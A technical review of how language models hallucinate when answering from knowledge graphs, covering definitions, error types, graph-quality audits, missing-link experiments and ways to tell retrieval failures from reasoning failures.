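# Hallucinated predictions and causal-chain errors when language models reason over knowledge graphs

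## How a language model uses a knowledge graph and what counts as an error

A knowledge graph is a store of facts in which nodes represent things or events and named links connect them. Wikidata is a public one, and companies such as Google, Amazon and Bloomberg keep their own. A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. It answers questions fluently, but some of its answers are false. Many developers therefore fetch facts from a knowledge graph and add them to the model's input before it answers, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. The facts help, but even with a correct graph in its input, a model can still name the wrong company or link true facts into a causal chain that never happened. Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations, and the usual definitions fit forecasts poorly.

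### Triples, paths and dates

People disagree about what "knowledge graph" means. *Knowledge Graphs*, a tutorial by Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues (2020), defines the term broadly as a graph of data that gathers and conveys knowledge of the real world, with nodes for entities and edges for the relations between them. The smallest unit is the triple. W3C's web standard specification, *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model*, defines a triple as having a subject, a predicate and an object, and a graph as a set of triples.

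Triples that share a node can join into a path. *Mitigating Hallucination by Integrating Knowledge Graphs into LLM Inference* (Wagner, Kitzelmann and Boersch, 2025), a review of nine systems, gives the example that Berlin is the capital of Germany and Germany is in Europe. These two triples share the node Germany and form a path of two hops.

The following graph is invented, and so are the strike and the companies in it:

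- (strike, triggered, port closure), 3 March
- (port closure, took place at, port), 3 March
- (port, ships, lithium salt)
- (lithium salt, is an input to, cell maker)
- (cell maker, supplies, car maker)

The list, read from top to bottom, is a path of five hops from the strike to the car maker. Only "triggered" records that one event caused another. The other four links give a location, a cargo and two supply relations, and none of them records that the closure affected anyone's production.

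A graph whose facts carry dates is called a time-stamped graph or, in the literature, a temporal knowledge graph. In the invented graph, only the strike and the closure have dates, so a reader cannot tell from the graph alone whether the cell maker was still supplying the car maker in March. Gaps are normal, and Hogan and colleagues explain that a graph represents incomplete information by leaving out the edge. A missing edge can therefore mean either that the relation does not exist or that nobody entered it. The invented graph shows no second source of lithium salt, but the cell maker may still have one.

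In this invented example, someone asks on 10 March, "Will the car maker cut output before 30 April?" Weeks later, after the company has cut output, someone asks, "Why did the car maker cut output in April?"

### From the question to the answer

The work between question and answer falls into four stages, and each can go wrong in its own way.

The system begins by linking the question to nodes. In most of the nine systems in the review, a language model picks entity names out of the question and the system looks for nodes with those names. *CypherBench* (2024), a test of how well models query graphs, lists entity linking among the frequent errors. For example, one query used the name "Natara River" when the graph's node was named "Natara". Wagner and colleagues found that most of the nine systems did not address this problem, while three matched names by similarity of meaning. *MARS* (2026)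 uses a separate program to link entities before retrieval starts. In the invented example, the forecast question names only the car maker, so the system can start only from that node.

Next the system retrieves a subgraph, the part of the graph it will use for the question. Some systems fix a sequence of relations in advance and follow it from the entry node. Others extend the path one relation at a time and let a language model choose each step. A third group takes everything next to the entry node and ranks it. *KG-Guard* (Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz, 2026) searches outward from the entities in the question, then solves an optimisation problem to select a compact part of the results. How far the search reaches matters a good deal. In the invented graph, the strike is five hops from the car maker, against the direction of the links. A search that stops after two hops returns the cell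 maker and the lithium salt, and the model never receives the closure.

The third stage turns the subgraph into text, because a language model takes a sequence of words as input. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*, Li, Han and colleagues (2025) write each triple as a bare string such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001" and put about twenty of these strings into a fixed template, followed by the question. Two of the nine systems in the review write sentences instead. In a bare string, only word order shows the direction of a link, and a date is lost unless the template has a place for it. Li and colleagues also argue that isolated triples give the model much less context than ordinary prose does, which makes it rely on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it learned in training.

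Last, the model generates an answer, in a format that varies between systems. Li and colleagues prompt the model for the names of the answer entities and forbid explanation. Sawczyn and colleagues have the model return answer nodes, a short summary of its reasoning and the triples that it cites as evidence, and they let it reply "unknown". The second format is easier to audit because a checker can look up the cited triples, although the model may not have relied on them. Sawczyn and colleagues also restrict answers to nodes in the retrieved subgraph, but the model can still choose the wrong node. On the test questions of WebQSP, a standard question set, 46% of the returned entries were wrong answers and another 6% were abstentions. Some of those failures come from retrieval, but models also err when the right answer is among the retrieved facts.

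### Truth and support

A statement in an answer can be false, unsupported by the retrieved facts, or both. The literature often calls a false statement a factuality hallucination and an unsupported one a faithfulness hallucination, though *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that several overlapping schemes are in use and the terms are not yet settled. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) has an example of each. In the first, a response gives the number of EU states that use the euro as 19, which is false because the benchmark's correct number is 20 (a figure that changes whenever another country adopts the euro). In the second, a response gives the number of attackers killed as four, which is unsupported because the retrieved news report gives three, whatever the real number was.

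All four combinations occur. Suppose the invented graph also contains the triple (port, run by, Firm A), but Firm A in fact sold the port in February.

- "The cell maker supplies the car maker" is true, and a triple supports it.
- "The dockers went on strike over pay" is true in the invented story, but no triple mentions pay.
- "Firm A runs the port" is false, and a triple supports it.
- "A fire closed the port" is false, and no triple supports it.

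These statements need different repairs. The statement about Firm A repeats an error in the graph, and graphs do contain such errors. The statement about pay presumably came from the model's training. A casual user may welcome it, but someone who has to trace every statement to a record cannot accept it.

An unsupported claim may contradict a triple, as the fire does, or merely go beyond the graph, as the remark about pay does. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) build their formal definitions on this difference in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference facts and c a single claim in an answer, and write R ⊨ c when the facts give sufficient evidence for the claim. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains any claim for which R ⊨ c does not hold. It fails the correctness test if it contains a claim that R contradicts (R ⊨ ¬c), or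 a specific factual claim that is untrue. In their worked cases, the two tests agree on a correct answer that stands alone, a correct answer with a false detail added, and a wrong answer. They disagree on a correct answer with a true addition that the reference lacks, which fails the faithfulness test but passes the correctness test.

The choice between testing for faithfulness and testing for correctness can outweigh everything else in an evaluation. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for correctness, then asked language models to judge the same answers. Of the 147 answers from one small model that the human annotator had accepted, GPT-5.4 flagged 144 as errors when the prompt described faithfulness and 40 when it described correctness. With the correctness prompt, it also missed 17 real errors. Claude Opus 4.7's false alarms fell only from 28 to 24, so two strong judges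 can interpret the same loose instruction very differently. The questions were short and in English, and the researchers note that when a system answers from retrieved evidence, it is often right to test whether that evidence supports the answer.

Their correctness test has a weakness when applied to graphs, because it assumes the reference is reliable. If the model correctly states from memory that Firm B now runs the port, the claim still fails because it conflicts with the graph's outdated triple. To check whether a claim is true, an auditor needs access to sources outside the graph.

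Studies of graph-based systems do not always distinguish the two tests. Li and colleagues describe hallucinations as output that is inconsistent with the retrieved knowledge, but they label answers by comparing them with reference answers, which tests truth. Sawczyn and colleagues count an answer node as hallucinated whenever it is missing from the list of correct answers. Under that rule, a model passes if it guesses the right node from memory, but if retrieval missed the right node, it fails whichever retrieved node it picks, unless it abstains. Both rules are reasonable ways to measure accuracy, but a low "hallucination rate" under either is no evidence that a system's answers are based on its graph.

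Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Context?*, measure separately whether a response is true and whether the supplied context supports it. They extract triples from the model's response, the correct answer and the context, then score the response against each of the other two. They combine the scores with a harmonic mean, 2GC/(G + C), where G is the similarity to the correct answer and C the similarity to the context. Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.18, while two scores of 0.5 give 0.5, so the harmonic mean heavily penalizes uneven scores. The separate scores are more useful for finding faults, because a combined score of 0.18 could mean that either truth or support has failed.

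### Why forecasts need their own definition

Neither test works for the question of 10 March. A graph of past events doesn't contain the outcome, so a strict support test would reject every forecast, even a careful one. The truth test can't be applied until 30 April, and even then a single outcome reveals little about the quality of the forecast, because events correctly given a 70% probability still fail to happen about 30% of the time. A wrong forecast is therefore not in itself a hallucination. *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering benchmark, makes a distinction that also applies well to forecasts. It counts every incorrect output as an error, but calls it a hallucination only if the model generated an unsupported real-world fact.

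A correct answer may be worthless as a forecast. Chi, Chamoun and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can be right because it remembers the outcome from training, or can reach the right answer through fabricated evidence or an unsupported causal story. *WorldReasoner*, their framework for testing forecasts on past events, therefore scores the outcome, the evidence and the reasoning separately.

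Readers can judge a forecast's evidence on the day it is made. A forecast is invented if its stated evidence is absent from the retrieved facts, dated after the forecast date, or irrelevant to the outcome. Suppose that on 10 March a model gives a 70% chance of a production cut in the fictional example. If it cites a warning from the cell maker that is not in the graph, the forecast is invented, even if the car maker does cut output in April. The forecast is also invented if the model cites the city where the car maker has its head office, because that fact is real but irrelevant to the question. If the model cites the closure and the supply path, and labels the effect on production as its own inference, the forecast is not invented, even if the factory runs at full speed until May.

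Chi and colleagues use similar categories when people check the events in their after-the-fact reference graphs. Reviewers reject an event if it is fabricated, wrongly dated, inconsistent with its cited source, or real but causally irrelevant. We count an inconsistency with the source as absent evidence because the fact as stated is not in the record.

Chi and colleagues admit only evidence with a timestamp earlier than the simulated forecast date. For a forecast made on 10 March, this would exclude anything from that day. They acknowledge that whole-day timestamps can miss leaks within a day. The date an event was reported can also matter more than the date it happened. If the cell maker ran short of salt on 9 March and the news came out on the 12th, a forecaster on the 10th could not have known about the shortage.

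### The error types

The table shows eight errors on the invented graph. The outputs are invented too.

| Error | Invented output | What the invented graph holds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity | "The port supplies the car maker." | The cell maker supplies it. |
| Changed relation | "The cell maker owns the car maker." | The link is "supplies". |
| Reversed link | "The car maker supplies the cell maker." | The link runs the other way. |
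| Skipped link | "Lithium salt goes straight to the car maker." | The salt goes to the cell maker, which supplies the car maker. |
| Invented link | "The cell maker warned the car maker on 8 March." | No such event. |
| Supply link read as a cause | "The car maker cut output because the port closed." | A supply path, with no causal claim after the closure. |
| Later evidence used | On 10 March: "Output will fall, since the cell maker stopped its line on the 20th." | Nothing of the kind by the forecast date. |
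| Probability without support | "There is an 85% chance of a cut." | Nothing on the cell maker's stocks or on other sources of salt. |

Other lists classify the errors differently. Arumugam and colleagues sort mismatched triples into wrong relations, wrong entities, extra triples and missing ones. In *StressEval*, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2026) had a language model use seven patterns to classify failures on graph questions where the facts were sufficient. The patterns include skipped hops and reversed relations, and some errors that the table leaves out, such as returning two of three correct answers, or reading "after 2010" as if it included 2010, which slightly changes the question.

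Reversed links are common, and easy to overlook because every word in the sentence is right. *CypherBench* reports them among the frequent errors of both models it analysed. Arumugam and colleagues give an example of two sentences that differ only in who beat whom. Seven standard measures of text similarity scored this pair almost as high as a pair with a harmless change of word order. Their own graph-based measure scored the reversed pair 0.48, just below the 0.5 cut-off, so it narrowly detected the error.

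Reading a supply link as a cause is a subtler error, because the output may well be true. *Beyond the Parameters* (Bansal and Agarwal, 2026), a survey of ways to supply models with context, lists as one limit of graph retrieval that ordinary edges are associative and not explicitly causal. A "supplies" edge shows that a disruption could spread from supplier to customer, but whether it did depends on factors such as how much salt the cell maker had in stock. If the invented car maker did cut output because of the closure, the sentence in the table is true but the graph does not support it, and an auditor who checks only for truth will pass it.

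## Checking the graph for false, missing and misdated links

A model that accurately repeats a false triple still gives a false answer, so it makes sense to check the graph before blaming the model. False triples are a greater risk when a language model built the graph. *Causal-Counterfactual RAG* (Khadilkar and Gupta, 2025) warns that a model extracting causes from text may mistake correlation for causation or invent links, and that the system then treats these errors as ground truth.

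A program can quickly check whether links have readable dates, source records and sensible endpoints. Checking whether the links are true takes much longer, because someone has to read the sources.

### What a program can check

In *Causals*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2026) published a check of the first kind on their own graph, which language models extracted from news reports. The graph, also called Causals, has 369,184 nodes and 1,272,418 links. Of these links, 55.28% record only that a news report mentions something, and another 3.12% join variants of the same entity. The other 529,414 relate two things, such as a supplier and its customer.

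Only 15,707 of the graph's more than one million links (1.23%) are causal claims that someone could use to answer "why" questions. These links have the relation type TRIGGERED or STATED_CAUSE.

| Check | Result in Causals |
|---|---|
| Relations with no specific type | 165,458, or 31.25% of the links that relate two things |
| Links with a value in the main date field | 264,439, or 20.78% of all links |
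| Values in that field that a standard date reader rejects | 36,812, or 13.9% of the values present |
| Causal claims that do not join two events | 819 of 15,707, or 5.2% |
| Causal claims with no source record | 1,223 of 15,707, or 7.8% |
| Largest connected piece of the causal part | 4,663 of 18,418 nodes, or 25.3% |

Relations with no specific type have the label OTHER. This label shows that two things are related but not how, so a model has to guess the type of relation.

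The dates matter most for forecasting. The reader rejects dates because of their formatting, so a rejected date may be correct and an accepted one may be wrong. But a system that admits only evidence from before 10 March must either drop the links that have no readable date, which loses most of the graph, or keep them and risk letting in later evidence. The source's publication date is safer for a forecast, and the system can often use it instead, because 94.85% of the links that relate two things point to a source record and every publication date in the graph is readable.

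The 819 odd causal claims break the graph's convention that both ends of a causal claim should be events, but they are only suspected errors. In the invented example, (strike, triggered, port) would break this convention because the second node should be the closure. Lin and colleagues leave the exceptions for human review and think some may come from older labelling practices.

The causal part of the graph is also badly fragmented. Its 18,418 nodes fall into 5,784 separate pieces, averaging about three nodes each, so most causal chains end after a link or two. In the full graph, 91.33% of the nodes belong to one connected piece, held together by links such as mentions, supply and ownership. A long path between two events will therefore usually contain links that nobody recorded as causes.

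Long paths are also hard to search. Lin and colleagues started from 100 nodes and followed outgoing links. The median number of other nodes within reach was 1 after one hop, 20 after two and 1,255 after three. The means were higher, at about 13, 431 and 4,425, because a few starting nodes reached far more nodes than the rest, including one that reached 37,923 in three hops. The invented strike is five hops from the car maker, so in a graph like this one a system could not simply give the model everything in between.

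These checks don't measure semantic accuracy, the share of links that correctly describe the world, and Lin and colleagues give no estimate of it. Outsiders can't easily estimate it either, because the public files omit the article text, headlines, web addresses and event names. A causal claim between two events appears as a link between two unnamed nodes, so a reader needs the original articles to judge it.

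### Reading a sample of links

An auditor with access to the sources can draw links at random and read the article behind each one. Suppose the draw produces (cell maker, supplies, car maker) from the invented graph. The auditor should answer several questions separately, because the answers call for different repairs:

- Does the article support the link at all?
- Are these the right companies, or has the system confused one of them with a subsidiary or a namesake?
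- Does the link run the right way?
- Is "supplies" the right relation, or does the article report only talks about a supply contract?
- Is the date the day the contract began or the day the article appeared, and has the contract since ended?

Before starting, the auditor should settle which way causal links point, because a name like STATED_CAUSE could mean that the first event caused the second or that the second caused the first.

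If a share p of n randomly drawn links is correct, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 360 correct links out of 400, the estimate is 90%, give or take 3 points. The formula works poorly for very small samples or when p is close to 100%.

A plain random sample of 400 links from Causals would include about 221 mentions and only 5 causal claims, far too few to judge the causal part. It is better to draw a separate sample for each important relation type. *KGEval* (2016), an early method for estimating graph accuracy, argued for separate figures, which show where a graph is strong or weak.

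Sampling links in groups further reduces how much auditors have to read. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) describes a design that samples clusters of links and caps the number that people check in each. In a news graph, a cluster could be all the links from one article, which the auditor reads only once. But links from one article tend to be right or wrong together, so ten of them provide less information than ten from separate articles. The simple formula therefore understates the margin of error.

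Sometimes an auditor only needs to decide whether to accept a batch of links. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) covers acceptance sampling, in which the number of errors in a sample determines whether the whole batch passes. Suppose the links must be at least 97.4% accurate. If their true accuracy were lower, there would be less than a 5% chance that 114 randomly chosen links would all be correct. An auditor who checks 114 random links and finds no errors can therefore pass the batch with 95% confidence.

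### A review of 492 events

Chi and colleagues had people review events from WorldReasoner's reference graphs, which a language model builds after each forecast question resolves. The reviewers rejected events that were fabricated, misdated, unsupported, irrelevant or duplicated.

The reviewers accepted 336 of 492 events (68.3%). The cited source did not match the event in 60 cases (12.2%), the date was wrong in 27 (5.5%), and 26 events (5.3%) were fabricated. The reviewers skipped the other 43 or could not verify them.

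The margin of error on the 68.3% is about 4 points (1.96 × √(0.683 × 0.317/492)), but the real uncertainty is larger. If all 43 unresolved events were sound, the share would be 77.0%, so the treatment of those events matters more than sampling error. Errors in the same graph may also be correlated, because its events share articles and a builder. The graphs average about 23 events, so if the reviewers checked whole graphs, even a correlation of 0.1 would widen the margin to about 7 points.

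A source mismatch means that the source doesn't support the event as recorded in the graph, though the event may still have happened. A wrong date can be harmless in an explanation but can invalidate a forecasting test by putting an event on the wrong side of the forecast date.

These events came from graphs with automatic quality controls, but the controls did not keep bad events out. A graph had to contain more than ten events and a causal chain of at least three hops, among other requirements. If a graph fell short, the builder added intermediate causes and tried again. Minimums like these could encourage padding, because a made-up intermediate event meets them as well as a real one does.

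The reviewers did not check every causal link between the events. The accuracy of those links could be well below 68%, because a link can be false even when both of its events are real.

### How errors compound along a chain

A chain is correct only if all of its links are. If each link is correct with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of k links is correct with probability pᵏ. At 90% accuracy per link, a four-link chain is right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). For four-link chains to be right 90% of the time, each link must be about 97.4% accurate, since 0.9^(1/4) ≈ 0.974. The threshold in the acceptance example comes from this calculation.

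The events have to be sound as well. A four-link chain joins five events. If each event had a 77% chance of being sound, a generous figure from the WorldReasoner review, and errors were independent, all five would be sound only about 27% of the time.

Errors are often not independent. Suppose the extraction program had merged two companies with similar names into one "cell maker" in the invented graph. The salt might go to the first company while the second supplies the car maker. Each link would come from an accurate article, but the chain would be broken because the links involve different companies. A badly misread article can also produce several false links.

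Whether errors in different links are independent matters less than one might expect. Suppose every link is 90% accurate. If the errors always fall in the same chains, 90% of four-link chains are correct. If they never coincide, errors in each link make a different 10% of the chains wrong, leaving 60% correct. If the errors are independent, 66% are correct, which is close to the bottom of that range. Dependence between facts can also reduce the amount of checking needed. *KGEval* gives an example in which judging three of eight connected facts was enough to work out the accuracy of the whole set.

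Selection is a bigger problem, because the calculation assumes that the links in a chain are as accurate as the average link, and a search doesn't pick links at random. If no true path connects the strike to the car maker, any path the system finds must contain at least one false link, however accurate the graph is overall. An auditor should therefore also sample from the links that the system retrieves for real questions.

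### Missing links

To find links missing from a graph, an auditor has to choose some articles, list the facts in them by hand, and look for each fact in the graph, because reading the links already there cannot reveal the missing ones.

A fact missing from the graph can still be true, sometimes because the publishers removed links on purpose. Lin and colleagues removed 82,921 nodes representing people from Causals to protect privacy. These and other exclusions reduced the number of links by about 26%, from 1,729,393 to 1,272,418. If a system finds no link between a company and its founder in this graph, it can safely say only that the graph does not contain one.

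Li and Song (2026), in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence*, show that no hard rule based only on the available graph evidence, however strict, can reject every unsupported line of reasoning that is false and keep every one that is true. The invented graph looks the same whether or not the cell maker has a second source of salt, so a rule that uses only the graph must produce the same result in both cases. To avoid this, the system can consult other evidence or answer "unknown".

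Several teams have deliberately removed supporting triples to see how systems respond. *MissDiag* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 systems on 1,050 questions, removing up to 30% of the links that came with each question. It scored answers with F1, which combines the share of returned answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the system returns. When links next to the answer were missing, every system lost between 10.3 and 21.3 points. When the missing links were next to the entity in the question and did not touch the answer, the four language models that received the graph directly lost at most 3 points, and some older systems trained for graph questions improved, one of them by 24.1 points, presumably because they had fewer distracting links.

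When links near the answers were missing, the four language models lost an average of 30.2 points on questions with several correct answers, compared with 14.4 on questions with a single answer. Scores also fell more with small supporting graphs than with large ones, which are more likely to contain another route to the answer.

A fall in F1 does not show that a system hallucinated, because an answer of "unknown" scores zero, just as a wrong name does. When the decisive link is missing, the question may be unanswerable, in which case "unknown" is the right reply.

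Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Breaks Knowledge Graph based RAG?*, tried to avoid this problem by removing the direct triple and keeping another path to the answer. They used a program to find rules in three graphs, such as "if X is Y's sibling, then Y is X's sibling", and removed only triples that a rule could recover. Six systems then answered questions about the removed triples. Correct responses became much less likely to include the answer whose triple was missing, in every system and every graph. Systems trained on the task held up better than those that relied on prompts alone.

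When a system finds none of the links relevant to a question, it may answer from an irrelevant path. In one case, a system was asked for the source of the estimated number of mortgages in New York City. The correct answer was the US Department of Housing and Urban Development, but the system retrieved a path from New York City through "Phone Number" to Pace University, and the model answered "Pace University".

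Some of the remaining paths only weakly support the expected answer. In one example, person 139 is person 14's father and person 205 is person 14's uncle. The benchmark's expected answer is that 205 is 139's brother, but 205 could just as well be the mother's brother. Zhou and colleagues accepted rules that held in as few as 30% of the cases in the graph, so a model would sometimes be right not to draw the expected conclusion. They did check separately that removing the triples had not made the questions unanswerable.

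In the main tests, Zhou and colleagues replaced all names with random numbers so that the models could not rely on memory. When they restored the names, scores rose substantially on both complete and incomplete graphs. This suggests that models fill gaps with parametric knowledge. The resulting answers may be correct, but users could wrongly believe that they came from the graph.

Developers can also have a model fill in missing links before anyone asks a question. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) tests such repairs after deleting important triples, and measures separately whether a new link matches a deleted triple and whether a source passage supports it. Both measures are necessary because a model can restore a true link without a passage to support it. A careful developer would label such links as inferred so that later readers don't mistake them for records.

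### How extraction quality affects answers

False and missing links usually arise together, when a program turns text into triples. In *Dissecting GraphRAG*, Nishida, Munne and colleagues (2026) measured how these errors affect answers. They built graphs from 1,500 biomedical abstracts and 4,051 Wikipedia articles, each in three versions. People had written the triples for the first version, small models trained on the task extracted those for the second, and GPT-4o-mini, with only a few examples in its prompt, extracted those for the third. GPT-4o then answered questions from each graph. The score was the share of all correct answers that appeared in its responses.

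With the best settings for the rest of the system, replacing the human triples with those from GPT-4o-mini cut the score from 56.7% to 28.0% on the biomedical questions and from 26.7% to 21.1% on the Wikipedia questions. In a comparison of all three versions under the same settings, the small trained models did better than GPT-4o-mini on both sets.

The biomedical results suggest that false links account for much of the harm to answers. GPT-4o-mini found 90.2% of the relations that people had marked, compared with 70.2% for the small models, but only 38.2% of the relations it extracted were correct, compared with 66.0%. Although it missed fewer relations, its graph produced worse answers. On the Wikipedia articles, only 10.8% of GPT-4o-mini's relations were correct, and it found only 18.7% of those that people had marked.

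These precision figures may be slightly too low, because a true relation counts as an error if the annotators overlooked it. Nishida and colleagues did not penalize extra answers in the question test, because an answer missing from the graph might still be correct. Their scores therefore measure how many correct answers a system lost, but not how many false ones it added.

A good graph also did not guarantee good answers. Even with human triples, the score on the biomedical questions fell from 56.7% to 24.4% when the researchers grouped the links into larger, less focused units before retrieval. Better extraction models should narrow the gap with human triples, and current models are far ahead of GPT-4o-mini. But in a comparison where one model both extracted the triples and wrote the text summaries for retrieval, replacing GPT-4o-mini with Llama-3.1-70B raised the biomedical score only from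 16.9% to 21.1%.

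## Finding out whether retrieval or reasoning failed

When the graph is sound but the answer is wrong, either the system failed to retrieve the right triples, or it retrieved them and the model misinterpreted or didn't use them. The difference matters because a longer search may fix a retrieval failure but can make a reasoning failure worse by giving the model more to process. Right answers need checking too, because the model may have produced them from its training data without using the graph.

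### Four runs of the same question

An auditor can separate these cases by asking the same question four times, each time in a fresh session with the same model and settings:

- Run 1 gives the model no graph, so it has to rely on parametric knowledge.
- Run 2 gives it the subgraph that the system normally retrieves.
- Run 3 gives it a subgraph that the auditor knows to contain the answer and the whole path leading to it.
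- Run 4 repeats run 3 with the decisive triple altered, so that the graph now supports a different answer.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Altered answer | The system works as intended. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Altered answer | Retrieval failed. The model can use the triple when it has it. |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Any | Reasoning failed. Retrieval may have failed as well. |
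| Right | Wrong | Right | Altered answer | The retrieved subgraph misled the model. |
| Right | Right | Right | Original answer | The model answers from memory. |
| Right | Right | Right | Altered answer | The model knows the answer but follows the graph, including its errors. |

The subgraph in run 3 should be about as long as the one in run 2, since a model may find an answer in a short subgraph and miss it in a long one. In run 4, the new answer should be plausible, and no other triple should still support the old one. Answers vary between attempts, so the auditor should repeat each run several times. The auditor should also record "unknown" separately from a wrong name.

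Instead of run 4, one can hide the names, as Zhou and colleagues did. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (2025) tests models with no added knowledge, with all the knowledge they need, and with the same knowledge under anonymised identifiers.

The effect in the fourth row of the table varies by model. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) substituted whole subgraphs and measured a drop of 0.068 in F1 compared with giving no context, but two of the six models showed no drop.

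### A case from the port example

Suppose someone asks about the invented graph, "Which port ships the material that the car maker's supplier uses?" The four runs go as follows:

1. With no graph, the model names a large, well-known port, which is wrong.
2. The system searches two hops from the car maker and retrieves the cell maker and the lithium salt. The model names the well-known port again.
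3. The auditor adds (port, ships, lithium salt), and the model names the right port.
4. The auditor changes that triple to (river terminal, ships, lithium salt), and the model names the river terminal.

Retrieval failed because the port is three hops from the car maker. Searching one hop further should fix that. But the model also made a mistake in run 2. Nothing in its input named a port, so it should have replied "unknown". The longer search will hide that mistake for this question but leave it in place for others.

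If the model had also named the well-known port in run 3, a longer search would not have helped. The same wrong answer with and without the graph suggests that the model is answering from memory instead of using the triple. A new wrong answer, such as the cell maker, suggests that the model misread the path.

### Three ways to connect the model and the graph

How far a model can stray from the graph depends partly on how the system connects them.

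In *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023), a fine-tuned model plans a sequence of relations before it sees any facts. For "Who is the child of Alice?", the plan might be "married to", then "father of". A program follows those relations from Alice and returns the matching paths, such as Alice to Bob to Charlie. The model then uses these paths to answer the question.

The model can invent a plan that matches nothing in the graph. In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, which tested all three methods described here, Dell'Oro found that 16% of the plans had no match. Such a plan does little harm by itself, since the program returns nothing for it. A plan that matches real but irrelevant facts can do more harm. On WebQSP, Luo and colleagues measured an F1 of 70.8 with the full method, 49.7 with no retrieved paths and 35.2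 with randomly chosen paths, so irrelevant facts were worse than no facts. On a harder question set, Complex WebQuestions, random paths did slightly better than no paths (37.6 against 33.8). The model also writes its final answer freely, so it can name something that appears in none of the paths.

In *Think-on-Graph* (2023), the model explores the graph one hop at a time. The system lists the relations attached to the current entity, and the model picks the most promising relations, then the most promising entities they lead to. After each hop, the model decides whether it has enough information to answer. With N parallel paths of at most D hops, this takes up to 2ND + D + 1 model calls, or 22 when N and D are both 3.

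If the paths reach the maximum length and the model still judges them insufficient, it answers from memory. A user who sees only the answer can't tell this happened, so the system should record it. It may happen often, since in Dell'Oro's tests GPT-4.1-nano produced no path in 77% of its runs and the larger GPT-4.1 produced none in 50%.

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) prevents the model from writing a path that does not exist in the graph. A program collects every path within two hops of the question's entities and stores them as a prefix tree, a structure that records which pieces of text can follow which. While the model writes a path, the system blocks any continuation that is not in the tree. The model then proposes an answer without this constraint. A second, general-purpose model reads ten such paths and proposed answers and writes the final answer, also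 without constraint.

Luo and colleagues report "zero reasoning hallucination", which means only that when the constrained model answered correctly, the paths it wrote existed in the graph. Without the constraint, 48.1% of correct answers on Complex WebQuestions had real paths, although the share of questions answered correctly hardly changed. In one unconstrained case, the model wrote a path giving Tampa as the birthplace of the American footballer JaMarcus Russell, then correctly answered "Mobile, Alabama". The constraint would have stopped the model from writing the false path, which matters to an auditor who reads the path as the explanation.

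A path that exists in the graph can still be the wrong one, just as KG-Guard can choose a wrong node from the graph. In the port example, a two-hop tree built from the car maker doesn't reach the port, so the model would have to write real paths that don't answer the question. The second model could still name the well-known port.

### When the answer is already in the context

*The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Victoria, estimates how many errors occur after retrieval has succeeded. The thesis tests KET-RAG, which builds a graph from documents and retrieves about 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of descriptions, relations, summaries and source text. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters answered 500 questions from each of three sets, all with questions that require combining several facts.

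| | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer present in the context | 90.8% | 77.2% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy, 8B model | 67.0% | 23.6% | 31.4% |
| Accuracy, 70B model | 78.0% | 35.2% | 48.8% |
| Share of the 8B model's errors with the answer present | 84% | 73% | 80% |
| Accuracy, 8B model with all three remedies | 79.8% | 35.6% | 64.8% |

Zarrinkia counts an error as a reasoning failure if the text of the correct answer appears in the context. By that measure, reasoning failures made up 73% to 84% of the smaller model's errors, and still 64% to 74% of the larger model's errors with a better prompt. Both models are now old and weak. Stronger ones should make fewer reasoning errors, so retrieval would account for a larger share of the errors that remain.

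These shares probably overstate the problem. A city's name can appear in the context without the facts that make it the answer, and the thesis would then count a retrieval failure as a reasoning failure. Run 3 avoids this by supplying the whole path. The thesis also counts "I don't know" as an error. On MuSiQue, the smaller model declined to answer 52.0% of the questions and answered 24.4% incorrectly, so many of its failures were not hallucinations.

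The thesis also did not include a run without context, so it is hard to tell how much of the models' performance came from training. Its tables imply that the smaller model correctly answered about 19 of the 46 HotpotQA questions whose answers were missing from the context. Those correct answers may have come from training or guessing, or the context may have contained them in different words.

Zarrinkia tested three remedies, none of which requires retraining the model or rebuilding the graph:

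- A structured prompt asks the model to write the question as triples with blanks and then fill the blanks from the context. The port question would become (?x, supplies, car maker), (?y, is an input to, ?x), (?z, ships, ?y). The format imitates SPARQL, a query language for graphs, but no database runs the query. Accuracy rose by 2.2 to 14.2 points.
- Compression keeps the facts closest to the question's entities, searching up to three hops away, and cuts the context by about 60%. It added an average of 6.0 points for the smaller model with the structured prompt, but cost that model 2.9 points without it.
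- Routing chooses a prompt to suit the type of question, and tries the other prompt if the model declines to answer.

With all three, the smaller model matched or beat the larger one without them, at about a twelfth of the price per token. Much of the gain seems to come from breaking the question into steps, whatever the format. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026), the paper version of the thesis, compared the structured prompt with ordinary sub-questions. The larger model did better with triples on all three datasets, but on HotpotQA the smaller one scored 75.6% with ordinary sub-questions and 70.6% with triples.

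The effect of compression depends on the system. On LightRAG, another system that builds a graph from documents, the structured prompt raised the larger model's accuracy by 2.2 to 7.6 points, while compression lowered it by 6.6 to 11.0 points. Zarrinkia attributes the drop to LightRAG retrieving more evenly relevant material, so cutting it removes useful facts along with the noise.

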